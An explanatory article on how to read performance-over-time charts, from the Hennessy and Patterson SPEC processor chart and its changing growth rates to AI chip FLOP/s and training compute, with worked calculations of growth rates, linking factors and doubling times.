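# Charts of computer performance over time, from Patterson and Hennessy's textbooks to machine-learning compute

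## How to read a chart of computer performance over time

A trend chart of computer performance plots a measure of hardware or computation against the date and usually gives a growth rate. The best-known example opens *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach*, the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, which has included a chart of processor performance since the 1990s. Newer charts show the performance of chips that run artificial intelligence, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the total computation used to train an AI model. Engineers use these charts to see where progress comes from. Forecasters extend the lines to argue about how fast AI will advance, and a modest change in slope can greatly alter a forecast over a decade.

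### Logarithmic scales

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than the equal amounts they represent on an ordinary linear axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a textbook chapter on economic growth, calls this a "ratio scale" and explains that a straight line on it means a constant growth rate and a steeper line means a faster one.

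The reason takes two lines of algebra. If a quantity starts at X₀ and grows at a rate r each year, then after t years

X = X₀ × (1 + r)^t

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln X = ln X₀ + t × ln(1 + r).

On a logarithmic axis, a quantity that grows at a constant rate r appears as a straight line with slope ln(1 + r). If the line bends, the growth rate changed. On a linear axis, a quantity that grows a thousandfold stays near the bottom of the chart for most of its history.

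A logarithmic scale makes large absolute gaps look small. In the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers twice a year, the two fastest machines were LineShine, in Shenzhen, and El Capitan, in California. They ran the ranking's test at 2,198 and 1,809 petaFLOP/s. (A petaFLOP/s is a million billion arithmetic operations a second.) On a logarithmic chart 20 centimetres tall that covers ten factors of ten, their points would differ in height by less than 2 millimetres. Yet the gap, 389 petaFLOP/s, is nearly the full speed of the tenth machine on the list.

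Trained readers also misread logarithmic charts. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and found that 93% read graphs correctly when both axes were linear, against 56% when both were logarithmic. A chart of performance over time is probably easier to read than one with two logarithmic axes, since its time axis is linear. Robinson's experiments in *Human Perception of Exponentially Increasing Data Displayed on a Log Scale* are closer to this case. People underestimated fast exponential growth when they forecast it from a linear chart and did better with a logarithmic one, but they estimated large values less accurately on the logarithmic scale.

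### Growth rates and doubling times

Two formulas cover most of what these charts report. For a quantity that goes from a first value to a last value over n years,

annual growth rate = (last ÷ first)^(1/n) − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate).

Suppose the best processor on sale scores 10, 20, 40, 80 and 80 in five successive years. The score rose eightfold in four years, so the annual growth rate is 8^(1/4) − 1, or 68%. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so the doubling time is four years divided by three, or 1.33 years.

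A common mistake is to divide the total growth by the number of years, which ignores compounding. Here that would give 700% ÷ 4 = 175% a year. In an example from CORE Econ, the same mistake turns China's 4.5% annual growth between 1960 and 2010 into 16.3%.

The rule of 70, a popular shortcut, estimates doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at 2% a year (35 years) but badly at the rates common in computing. At 50% a year it gives 1.4 years, while the exact formula gives 1.71, so the shortcut makes doubling look faster than it is. CORE Econ warns that the rule loses accuracy at high rates but gets the direction of the error wrong.

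### Two points or all of them

The formula above uses only the first and last values. That is an endpoint rate, and everything in between could change without affecting it. The alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of all the points,

ln(value) = a + b × t,

choosing a and b so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The growth rate is then e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b. The World Bank's *Methodologies* prescribes this fitted rate wherever a series is long enough, and cautions that it need not match the actual growth between any two dates.

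For the five scores above, the fit gives b = 0.555, which means growth of 74% a year and a doubling time of 1.25 years, compared with 68% and 1.33 years from the endpoints. Neither rate describes the scores well, because they doubled every year for three years and then stopped rising. The main thing to watch for in a long chart is a bend like this, since an average growth rate taken across it can be wrong for the periods both before and after.

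A fit also has the advantage of a margin of error. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues fitted such lines to data on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and gave a 90% confidence interval for each rate. A line through just the two endpoints always fits them exactly, so its rate looks precise however unreliable it is.

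How much the choice of points matters is clear from an old magazine article. Hardenbergh, in *CPU Performance*, published in Dr. Dobb's Journal in 1994, calculated how fast processors had been doubling in speed. The unit was the VAX-11/780, a 1978 minicomputer whose performance counted as 1. One pair of machines was the 6502, the August 1975 chip inside the Apple II, and Intel's 66-MHz Pentium of March 1993. The Pentium was 1,290 times as fast after 17.58 years:

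17.58 × log 2 ÷ log 1,290 = 1.70 years.

The other pair was the VAX itself and a 1993 computer with DEC's Alpha processor, which was 110.9 times as fast after 15 years:

15 × log 2 ÷ log 110.9 = 2.21 years.

Those doubling times correspond to growth of about 50% and 37% a year. Over another decade, the first rate would produce a 59-fold improvement and the second a 23-fold one.

Both calculations are right. In 1978 the minicomputer was 20 times as fast as a personal computer, and by 1993 the Alpha machine was less than twice as fast as a Pentium. Cheap machines were catching up with expensive ones, so they must have been improving faster. The least certain number is the Apple II's speed, which Hardenbergh estimated from experience at one-twentieth of a VAX. But an error of that sort has little effect over a long period. If the Apple II was really twice as fast as the estimate, the doubling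 time rises only from 1.70 to 1.88 years.

Forecasts of processor performance have been both too low and too high. Hardenbergh expected the doubling time to lengthen to three years after about 1996, but performance kept growing at about 52% a year until 2003, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of the Hennessy and Patterson textbook. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems was too optimistic when he announced in 1985 that Sun's SPARC processors would double in speed every year for ten years.

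### Benchmark scores

Reading a chart requires knowing what the vertical axis measures as well as the slope. For general-purpose processors, the vertical axis usually shows a benchmark score, a number based on how long a machine takes to finish a fixed set of tasks.

The textbook chart uses benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988. Most of the benchmark programs come from real applications, such as compilers, chess engines and weather models. For each program, the score is the running time on a reference machine divided by the running time on the machine under test. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine took 1,775 seconds to run a Perl interpreter and another computer took 354 seconds, so the other computer scored about 5.

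SPEC combines the results from n programs by taking the geometric mean of their ratios, which is the nth root of their product. With an ordinary average, the comparison between two computers would depend on the reference machine. Suppose computer A is twice as fast as B on one program and half as fast on another. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so A looks 25% faster. With A as the reference, B looks 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 either way. SPEC has changed its reference machine several times, and the textbook chart uses the VAX-11/780, but with the geometric mean this choice doesn't affect how two computers compare.

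The benchmark version matters much more. SPEC released processor suites in 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2017, and the latest, with 52 benchmarks, in May 2026 (SPEC, 2026). The programs, their inputs and the rules all change between versions, and SPEC offers no formula for converting scores between them. Anyone who wants a single line across decades has to calculate a linking factor from machines with scores on both versions, and any error in that factor carries over to the line.

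A SPEC score depends on the memory and the compiler (the software that translates programs into machine instructions) as well as the processor, so a higher score may not mean a faster processor. SPEC also publishes both "speed" scores, for finishing one copy of a task, and "rate" scores, for running many copies at once. A computer that runs eight copies in a third of the reference time gets a rate score of about 24. Adding processor cores can therefore raise a rate score without making any single copy finish sooner.

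### Peak FLOP/s, precision and sparsity

Charts of AI chips mostly use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic calculation on numbers with fractional parts. One teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion of these per second.

The performance figure is usually the peak, which is calculated rather than measured. It is the number of arithmetic units times the operations each performs per clock tick times the ticks per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that each of NVIDIA's first Tensor Cores, units specialized for matrix arithmetic, did 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick, and each step counts as two operations. A chip with 500 of them running at a billion ticks a second would have a peak of 64 trillion operations a second, or 64 TFLOP/s.

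Precision is the number of bits used to represent each number. It can be 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, labeled FP64 down to FP4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but reduces storage and computation. AI developers have been moving to lower-precision formats, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI chips. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak rate, and sometimes more than doubles it. NVIDIA's B300, a 2025 chip, has a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 4,500 at 8 bits and 14,000 at 4 bits. If a chart switches from 16 bits to 4 partway along, the change of format alone can raise the plotted performance about sixfold.

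Sparsity adds another factor of two. Chips with this feature skip zeros, provided that at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) notes that the feature doubles the nominal rate on datasheets, just as halving the precision does. Rates without it are called "dense". To use the feature, someone has to set half of a model's learned numbers to zero. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports a test in which this cut the reasoning accuracy of the language model Qwen3 from 54% to 15%. For most purposes, the dense figure is the one to compare.

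### Peak and delivered performance

Delivered performance is what a machine achieves on an actual workload, and it can reverse a ranking based on peak performance. El Capitan has the higher peak of the two supercomputers above, 2,821 petaFLOP/s against LineShine's 2,736. But LineShine is faster on Linpack, a test that solves a large system of linear equations, because it delivers 80% of its peak and El Capitan delivers 64%. Results also vary widely between tests. On HPCG, which depends much more on memory, TOP500 lists LineShine at 22 petaFLOP/s, under 1% of its peak. On a test that allows lower precision, LineShine reaches 7,920 petaFLOP/s, 360 times its HPCG result.

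AI training falls somewhere in the middle. Engineers track it as model FLOPs utilization, the rate a training job achieves divided by the hardware's theoretical peak. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% of the B300's dense 16-bit peak, or roughly 470 TFLOP/s per chip, for the first and longest stage of Beam's training. The two models have different designs, so the gap does not show that newer chips are harder to use. But utilization varies enough that a chart of peak performance can mislead, since training runs no faster if a chip's peak doubles while utilization halves.

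Researchers who still chart peak performance have a decent reason to. Del Sozzo and colleagues wanted to compare chips from 2007 to 2025. No benchmark or AI model covers the whole period, but peak figures exist for all the chips and are defined consistently. The resulting line shows how the hardware's maximum performance grew.

### Ratios and totals

A reader can check the growth rate of performance per watt or per dollar by dividing the yearly growth factor of performance by that of power or price. In the NVIDIA data, the 16-bit peak of each year's best chip grew 68.7% a year and its rated power 8.6%. Since 1.687 ÷ 1.086 = 1.553, performance per watt should have grown about 55% a year, and a separate fit to the data gives 55.4%. For performance per dollar, it also matters whether the author adjusted prices for inflation.

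Training compute is a total amount of work (FLOP) rather than a speed (FLOP/s). *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* defines it as the compute used in a model's final training run, excluding experiments and abandoned attempts. A thousand chips that each deliver 400 TFLOP/s for 30 days perform about 10²⁴ operations. The total can grow because chips get faster or because a company buys more of them or runs them for longer, so a chart of training compute can climb much more steeply than a chart of chip speed.

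### Questions to ask of any chart

- Which measure is on the vertical axis? "AI performance" is not a unit. Look for the benchmark version or, for FLOP/s, the precision and the word "dense" or "sparse".
- Which machines are on it? Epoch AI finds growth of 36% a year in 16-bit performance across AI chips from many makers, about half the rate for NVIDIA's best chip of each year.
- Which dates does it cover? If Hardenbergh had started the clock in January 1978, when the 6502 was already on sale inside the Apple II, the 1.70-year doubling time would have been about 1.5.
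- Which fit produced the rate? With the data in hand, drop the first or last machine and calculate again. Without the final year, the five scores in the earlier example grow 100% a year instead of 68% or 74%.
- What did the author hold constant? Precision, price and power can all drift while the line climbs. Hardenbergh's Alpha computer cost nearly $100,000 at a time when a complete PC, with the chip one generation before the Pentium, sold for $1,288.

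## The textbook chart of processor performance and how it is built

The seventh edition of *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025) opens with a chart titled "Growth in processor performance over 45 years". Each point shows how many times faster a computer is than the VAX-11/780 on SPEC's integer benchmarks, which do little floating-point arithmetic. The horizontal axis runs from 1978 to 2022, and the vertical axis is logarithmic. The points rise from 1 to 88,833. Hennessy and colleagues divide this growth into five periods, with annual rates of 25%, 52%, 23%, just under 12% and 9%.

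Patterson and Hennessy explain the method in one sentence of the caption. But the chart labels each point with its value, and those values and SPEC's published scores are enough to reconstruct most of the calculation.

### The machines

The chart is limited to computers with a single processor chip, typically with up to eight cores. From 1986 to 2003 it has one machine a year, roughly the fastest on sale. A few of the points:

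| Year | Machine | Performance (VAX-11/780 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | VAX-11/780, 5 MHz | 1 |
| 1986 | VAX 8700, 22 MHz | 5 |
| 1991 | HP 9000/750, 66 MHz | 51 |
| 1996 | Digital Alphastation 5/500, 500 MHz | 481 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium III, 1.0 GHz | 1,779 |
| 2003 | Intel Xeon EE, 3.2 GHz | 6,043 |
| about 2022 | Intel Xeon E-2388G, 3.2 GHz (boost to 5.1 GHz) | 88,833 |

The top score rises unevenly from one point to the next. It more than doubled in 1991 but rose only 28% in 1999. Most of the machines charted for the 1990s are Digital's Alpha workstations and servers, and every machine after the Athlon 64 of the mid-2000s has an Intel chip.

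### From SPEC scores to the VAX scale

The starting point for each machine is its SPEC integer speed score. Hennessy and colleagues use the "base" version, for which the tester must compile all programs written in the same language with the same settings. The "peak" version allows separate tuning for each program. One example in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the book's opening chapter, is a server with AMD's EPYC 7763 processor. Its speed on the ten integer programs of the 2017 suite ranged from 5.5 times that of the reference machine for a Go-playing program to 24.4 times for data compression. The score is the geometric mean of the ten ratios, 11.99.

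A linking factor then converts that score to the scale of the 2006 suite. Suppose two computers have scores on both suites. One scored 40 on the old suite and 5 on the new one, a ratio of 8, and the other scored 54 and 6, a ratio of 9. The linking factor is the geometric mean of these ratios, √(8 × 9), or 8.49. A newer computer that was tested only on the new suite and scored 10 then counts as 84.9 on the old scale. Repeating this for every change of suite converts scores back to the scale of the 1989 suite, for which SPEC's reference machine was the VAX-11/780.

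Hennessy and colleagues don't print their linking factors, but the recent ones can be worked out. SPEC (2022) lists a score of 15.9 for the Xeon E-2388G in an ASUS server. Dividing the plotted 88,833 by 15.9 gives a factor of 5,587. Dividing four other late points by the same factor also gives ordinary SPEC scores with one decimal place. 59,781 becomes 10.7, 69,279 becomes 12.4, 73,748 becomes 13.2 and 87,716 becomes 15.7. Four matches that close are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The ten points from 14,387 to 53,612 fit a different factor, 645.15, equally well, so they almost certainly come from the 2006 suite. Dividing 5,587 by 645.15 gives 8.66, so a score of 1 on the 2017 suite counts the same as a score of 8.66 on the 2006 suite.

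The link before that is less certain. In a statistical study of SPEC's records, Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, list 3,108 as the highest integer speed score on the 2000 suite. If that machine is the plotted 11,865, one point on the 2000 suite is worth 3.818 VAXes, and the link from the 2000 suite to the 2006 suite is 645.15 ÷ 3.818, or 169. The newest point on the chart is then

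15.9 × 8.66 × 169 × 3.818 ≈ 88,800.

The last factor combines the three earlier links, from the 1989 suite to the 2000 suite. A reader can add another machine to the chart by multiplying its 2017 score by 5,587.

### Checking the growth rates

The book does not explain how the authors obtained the growth rates. Calculating the rates from only the first and last machine of each period reproduces four of the five, which suggests but does not confirm that they used a similar method. The dates of the 31,999 and 49,935 points are also inferred, from the machines on the chart.

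| Period | First and last values | Endpoint rate | Stated rate | Doubling time at the stated rate | Stated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 1 to 5 | 22.3% | about 25% | 3.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 5 to 6,043 | 51.8% | about 52% | 1.66 years | 2 years (caption), 1.5 years (text) |
| 2003–2011 | 6,043 to 31,999 | 23.2% | 23% | 3.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 2011–2015 | 31,999 to 49,935 | 11.8% | less than 12% | 6.1 years | 6 years |
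| 2015–2022 | 49,935 to 88,833 | 8.6% | 9% | 8.0 years | 8 years |

The mismatch is in the first period. Going from 1 to 5 in eight years gives

5^(1/8) − 1 = 22.3% a year.

At 25% growth, the VAX 8700 would have reached almost 6. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even a true value of 5.49 gives a growth rate of only 23.7%. The stated doubling time of 3.5 years also fits 22%, the rate in the 2019 edition of *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*. Most likely, someone changed the rate without updating the doubling time.

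Another number in the caption does fit an earlier growth rate of 25%. Hennessy and colleagues put processors in 2003 at 25 times the performance they would have had if the earlier rate had continued. A 25% rate gives (1.52 ÷ 1.25)^17, or about 28, which is close enough for a rough figure, while a 22% rate gives about 42.

The 52% rate is much more solid. The endpoint calculation is

(6,043 ÷ 5)^(1/17) − 1 = 51.8% a year,

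and a line fitted to the logarithms of all 18 machines from 1986 to 2003 gives 52.0%. Two other charts agree. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, found a 28-fold improvement in mainstream processors between 1996 and 2004, which is also 52% a year. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows growth of more than 50% a year until about 2004, for both integer and floating-point programs. All of these charts depend on SPEC scores, so they test the choice of machines and the linking, and say little about whether SPEC's programs represent ordinary software.

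At 52% a year, performance doubles every 1.66 years. The doubling time for this period is given as 2 years in the caption and 1.5 years in the text. Over 17 years, doubling every 2 years produces a 362-fold improvement and doubling every 1.5 years a 2,580-fold improvement, while the machines on the chart improved 1,209-fold. The percentage is therefore a better basis for extending the line than either doubling time.

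Dividing the history into five straight segments was the authors' choice, and a smooth curve is also possible. Wang and colleagues fitted one to the average of all the machines in SPEC's records since 1995:

ln(score) = 2.69 × t^0.25 − 9.14,

where t is the number of months since August 1995. On this curve growth slows all the time, with no bends. The doubling that ended in March 2004 took 29 months, and the one that ended in October 2020 took 66. The curve is less believable at the beginning, where the doubling time is six months. No other chart shows growth that fast, and a formula of this shape is always steepest near its starting date.

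### How linking errors carry forward

Converting scores with a single factor works only moderately well for individual machines. Wang and colleagues tested the method on computers that had scores on both an old and a new suite, predicting the new score from the old one. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.78 for the change from the 1995 suite to the 2000 suite, 0.70 for the next change and 0.83 for the change to the 2017 suite. A more elaborate formula, which combined the old score with features such as clock rate and the number of cores, raised R² to 0.89 and 0.74 for the first two changes but lowered it to 0.80 for the third. They decided the improvement wasn't worth the effort and kept the single factor.

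Those figures describe how widely individual machines scatter around the average, and an average over hundreds of machines can be accurate even when the scatter is wide. But the textbook plots record-setting machines, which may not behave like the average one.

An error in a link shifts every later point by the same percentage, because each newer score is converted using all the earlier links. The most recent growth rate, which forecasters care about most, is the most sensitive to such an error because it covers a short period. If the 8.66 link is wrong by 10%, the five newest points all move by about 10%, and growth since 2015 could be anywhere from 7% to 10% a year. The 52% period is longer, and even if all three of its links were wrong by 10% in the same direction, the rate would stay between 49% and 54%. Over the full 44 years, a 10% error in one link changes the average growth rate by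 only about 0.3 percentage points.

### Why the programs change

SPEC needs linking factors because it changes its programs, which compiler writers learn to exploit. The 1989 suite included matrix300, a small floating-point program that spent 99% of its time on one line of code. IBM improved its compiler's handling of that line, and the program ran nine times as fast on the same hardware. Hennessy and colleagues count 82 programs across the six suites from 1989 to 2017. SPEC dropped about 70% of the programs in the 2000 and earlier suites at the next revision, and only gcc, a compiler, remains from 1989.

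It happened again with the 2017 suite. ServeTheHome, a website that covers server hardware, reports that more than 2,500 results now carry notes because of an Intel compiler optimization aimed at one program, which converts XML documents to HTML.

Programs also become dated. Hennessy and colleagues complain that a third of the 2017 programs are at least partly in Fortran, and doubt that the suite captures what is exciting about modern computing. The 2026 suite adds a Python interpreter and a neural machine translator (SPEC, 2026), but neither will affect this chart if it continues to use integer speed scores, because SPEC runs the interpreter only in its throughput tests and classes the translator as floating-point.

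The next linking factor will have to connect two quite different sets of programs. Of the ten integer speed programs in the 2017 suite, only gcc and the compression program xz are among the 13 in the 2026 suite, and SPEC has given the programs it kept new inputs, newer source code or both. In SPEC's trials, computers that did well on one suite tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was "far from perfect". The new scores will also be lower because the new reference machine is faster.

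There should at least be data for the calculation. Starting in August 2026, three months after the new suite's release, SPEC's rules required anyone submitting new 2017 results to submit 2026 results with them. The rules also set November as the end of 2017 submissions. Machines submitted under the 2017 suite between those two dates have scores on both suites.

### Libquantum and automatic parallelization

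The worst case of a single program inflating a score was libquantum, which simulates a quantum computer and was one of the 12 integer programs in the 2006 suite. Hennessy and colleagues describe an Intel processor that ran libquantum 7,300 times as fast as the reference machine, and the other 11 programs between 22 and 78 times as fast. Intel's compiler had split libquantum's work across all the processor's cores and packed the program's small integers together to save memory bandwidth.

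The geometric mean limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If the other 11 programs averaged 41, about the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale, the score with libquantum was

(41^11 × 7,300)^(1/12) ≈ 63.

One of the 12 programs would then have raised the score by 54%. Wang and colleagues found that libquantum had an outsized influence on scores, though the machines that did best on it didn't necessarily rank highest overall. They think this influence probably led SPEC to drop the program from the 2017 suite.

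Libquantum could have made the line steeper because compiler writers had a decade to work on the 2006 suite, so the inflation could grow over time. If it had raised every machine's score by the same percentage, the linking factors would have cancelled it out. A 54% gain spread evenly over eight years would by itself add about 5.5% a year to the line's growth rate. Dropping libquantum in 2017 would not have brought the line back down, because the link would have been calculated from machines whose 2006 scores were already inflated.

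Libquantum is the extreme case of automatic parallelization, in which the compiler divides a program written for one core among several. Hennessy and colleagues warn in the caption that the fastest results since 2007 have used automatic parallelization, which makes the speed of a single core harder to judge. Leaving those results out isn't practical. Preshing considered doing so in 2012, but it would have removed every result for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 processors. In the 2017 suite, Wang and colleagues found that 99.93% of speed results used automatic parallelization.

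It is hard to say how much automatic parallelization adds to scores. Wang and colleagues estimated that scores are about nine times as high with it as without it, after adjusting for the number of cores. But they did not adjust for the date, and the machines that use the feature are mostly newer, so much of that difference must be ordinary progress.

Preshing's approach was more informative. Preshing took 5,052 results for 715 processor models, removed the six programs that gained most from automatic parallelization, and recalculated the scores from the rest. Mainstream processors still became 4.6 times as fast in the eight years from January 2004, or 21% a year, close to the textbook's 23%. Putting the six programs back raised most scores on the 2006 suite by up to 25%, but it also raised the conversion factors, and the trend hardly changed. This is good evidence that the 23% rate is mostly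 real. Preshing's data can't confirm or refute the under-12% rate for 2011 to 2015, because they end in early 2012.

The 2026 suite won't make single-core speed easier to see, because SPEC still lets testers choose how to parallelize the programs in its speed tests.

### What the fastest machines leave out

The same processor can score differently in different computers. The Xeon E-2388G scored 15.9 in the ASUS server, 15.8 in a Lenovo server listed by SPEC (2022), and 14.6 in a Fujitsu server listed by SPEC (2021). The three servers had different amounts of memory and different software. The highest score is 9% above the lowest, a difference as large as a year of progress at the chart's latest rate.

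The textbook chart tracks the fastest machines, which improved at a different rate from ordinary ones. From 1996 to 2003 the textbook's machines improved by 44% a year, less than the 52% that Preshing found for mainstream processors between 1996 and 2004. The textbook series begins that period with an Alpha workstation and ends it with an Intel chip, while Preshing's line follows Pentiums and similar processors throughout. Until 2002, workstation processors were up to eight times as fast as mainstream ones on floating-point programs, but a workstation cost $10,000 or more. Buyers of ordinary PCs therefore saw faster progress over those years than the textbook chart shows. Average machines also improved faster during the later slowdown. The 66-month doubling time that Wang and colleagues found for the average machine in 2020 is equivalent to 13% a year, compared with 9% for the textbook's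 machines.

The chart leaves out throughput. Hennessy and colleagues compare two servers, one with 80 Intel cores and the other with 128 AMD cores. Their integer speed scores are 11.7 and 12.0, so they would be almost level on this chart, and both are well below the 15.9 of the eight-core Xeon E-2388G. But when running many programs at once, the AMD server does 1.54 times as much work as the Intel one. That difference can matter more to a company that runs a data center than the speed of a single task.

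## How the textbook's growth rates changed between editions

Hennessy and Patterson revise their chart for each new edition, and the growth rates in its caption have changed. New data explains some of the changes, while others look like slips in arithmetic or editing. The most consequential change was to the growth rate for the final segment of the line. In one edition it was 3.5% a year, which led to a forecast that processor performance would not double before 2038. In the next edition the rate for the years since 2015 was 9%.

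### What each edition showed

In the first edition (1990), Hennessy and Patterson wrote that the computer was "improving in performance faster than at any time in its history", a line that *The Impact of Memory and Architecture on Computer Performance* quotes. In later editions the chart is in the opening chapter, which was called *Fundamentals of Computer Design* in the third edition and has been called *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* since the fifth.

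A draft of the third edition still contains an older chart, almost certainly the one from the second edition of 1996. It runs from 1984 to 1995 on a linear axis and has two lines. The upper line follows the fastest machines and rises 58% a year. The lower line rises 35% a year and represents what better chip technology would have achieved without new designs. The draft's instructions for updating the figure include extending the lower line "by increasing by 1.35x each year", so that line shows an assumed growth rate, not measurements of machines.

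The captions of the later editions compare as follows, with all rates per year:

| Edition (copyright year) | Before the mid-1980s | Fast period | Latest period | Gain credited to processor design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (2003) | 35% | 58% | same as fast period | 15-fold by 2001 |
| Fourth (2007) | 25% | 52% | 20% since 2002 | 7-fold by 2002 |
| Fifth (2012) | 25% | 52% | at most 22% since 2003 | 25-fold by 2003 |
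| Sixth (2019) | 22% | 52% | 3.5% since 2015 | 25-fold by 2003 |
| Seventh (2026) | 25% | 52% | 9% since 2015 | 25-fold or 7.5-fold by 2003 |

The drop from 58% to 52% reflects a real slowdown. The values plotted in the later editions show the best machines improving 58% a year from 1986 to 1996 and 44% a year from 1996 to 2003. The second edition's rate was therefore about right when that edition came out, but the third edition kept the same rate after growth had slowed. The third edition's linear axis, which went up to 1,600, would have made the change hard to see.

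By contrast, later editions raised the estimates for the slower periods, which had started too low. The estimate for the years after 2002 rose from 20% to 22% and then 23% as more machines came out. The estimate for the years after 2015 rose much more, from 3.5% to 9%.

Hennessy and Patterson blamed the slowdown since 2015 on the end of Moore's law in the sixth edition, and on its "slowing" in the seventh. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They also corrected the doubling time in the sixth edition's caption, which was eight years for growth of 12% a year. The correct figure is about six years.

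### How much credit belongs to processor design

The chart supports an argument about where the speed came from. Hennessy and Patterson attribute the fast period to new processor designs, especially RISC (reduced instruction set computer) machines. Simpler instructions let designers concentrate on two techniques: working on several instructions at once, and adding caches, which are small, fast memories that hold frequently used data. To estimate how much this contributed, the authors assume that better chip technology alone would have raised performance at some lower, steady rate. The credit for design is the gap that opens up over 17 years:

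credit = (1.52 ÷ (1 + baseline rate))^17

The result depends heavily on which growth rate is used as the baseline. Besides the textbook's three rates, two other sources give possible baselines. Ekman, Warg and Nilsson (2004), in *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth*, estimated that transistor speed improved 20% a year between 1996 and 2004. Gwennap (1995), in *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, expected existing designs to gain about 40% a year just from faster clocks and larger caches.

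| Baseline | What it describes | Credit to design after 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | transistor speed alone (Ekman and colleagues) | 56-fold |
| 22% | processors before the mid-1980s (sixth edition) | 42-fold |
| 25% | processors before the mid-1980s (fifth and seventh editions) | 28-fold |
| 35% | early microprocessors | 7.5-fold |
| 40% | existing designs with faster clocks and larger caches (Gwennap) | 4-fold |

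The textbook's figures for this credit changed between editions and did not always match the baselines printed with them. The 15 in the third edition comes from 58% growth against 35%, since (1.58 ÷ 1.35)^17 is 14.5. The fourth edition's caption gave only a 25% baseline, but the sevenfold credit fits the 35% rate in the main text, since (1.52 ÷ 1.35)^16 is 6.7. The fifth edition switched the caption to the 25% baseline and a credit of about 25, but kept 35% and 7.5 in the main text a page later. The sixth edition lowered the caption's baseline to 22% but kept the credit of 25, which no longer fitted, and its main text still had 7.5. The seventh edition was the first to put both credits in the caption, each with its own baseline.

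Both factors can be right because they use different baselines. The 25% rate describes processors in general, including minicomputers such as the VAX. The 35% rate describes early microprocessors, which benefited more from progress in chip manufacturing. A factor of 25 or 28 therefore includes the gain from replacing minicomputers with microprocessors. The factor of 7.5 excludes that gain, so it is the better estimate of what RISC and later designs added.

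Even 7.5 probably overstates the hardware designers' contribution, because SPEC scores also depend on compilers. Gwennap estimated that better compilers added 5 to 10 percentage points a year to the 50% growth of Intel's x86 processors, the family used in PCs. Over 17 years, annual growth of 55% to 60% instead of 50% makes programs 1.7 to 3 times as fast. The contributions of hardware and compilers are hard to separate, since RISC designers relied on good compilers from the start. But the captions credit "architectural and organizational ideas" and don't mention compilers.

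A weaker version of the argument still holds. Under every baseline in the table, new designs and better compilers together made processors at least four times as fast as technology alone would have. Getting a more exact number requires deciding what counts as technology. Larger caches, for instance, need both more transistors and a designer who chooses to use them for cache.

### Independent recounts of the fast period

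Ekman and colleagues used SPEC's published integer results to test the common belief that performance grew more than 50% a year. They found that it did from 1985 to 1996, but that growth over the next seven and a half years was 41% a year, with signs of further decline. The textbook's own machines show nearly the same change, with growth falling from 58% to 44% in 1996. The chart has a single 52% line across both periods. Extending that line from 1996 would have overestimated performance in 2004 by about 75%.

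Their breakdown of the 41% is also useful. Clock rates rose 29% a year, of which faster transistors provided 20%. The rest of the clock increase came from longer pipelines, which split the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps so that the clock can tick faster. Dividing the yearly growth factors gives

1.41 = 1.20 × 1.075 × 1.093.

Longer pipelines contributed about 7.5% a year, and extra work per clock tick contributed about 9%. The 9% includes the effects of compilers, larger caches and cleverer designs. So even in the second half of the fast period, performance grew considerably faster than transistor speed.

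Preshing's recount doesn't show the 1996 bend, because it followed mainstream processors, which were still catching up with workstations. But it casts doubt on the claim in the sixth and seventh editions' caption that floating-point performance typically grew only 1 to 2 percentage points a year faster than integer performance. Preshing found that floating-point performance grew 64% a year before 2004, while integer performance grew 52%. After 2004, both grew 21% a year. Preshing drew the integer trend line by eye, which could explain a difference of a point or two, but not 12.

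The newest recount, Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), gives much lower rates. The post, on a blog about software engineering data, converts the integer scores to a common scale and fits a separate line to the results from each SPEC suite. The growth rates are 26.2% a year for the 1992 suite, 25.9% for 1995, 14.2% for 2000, 13.9% for 2006 and 10.5% for 2017. By this estimate, the average desktop computer became a little over 100 times as fast between 1992 and 2025.

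That total is implausibly low. Preshing's mainstream line rises 129-fold in about half the time, between 1996 and 2012, and the textbook's machines improved about 1,100-fold between 1992 and 2022. A likely reason for the low rates is that each line covers every machine that manufacturers submitted, including slow and cheap ones that arrived late in a suite's life and flattened the slope. The higher rates are more credible for the 1990s, because Ekman and colleagues, Preshing and the textbook all found growth above 40% a year with different methods. For the most recent suite, however, the blog's 10.5% is close to the textbook's 9%.

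### A 1995 projection for the year 2000

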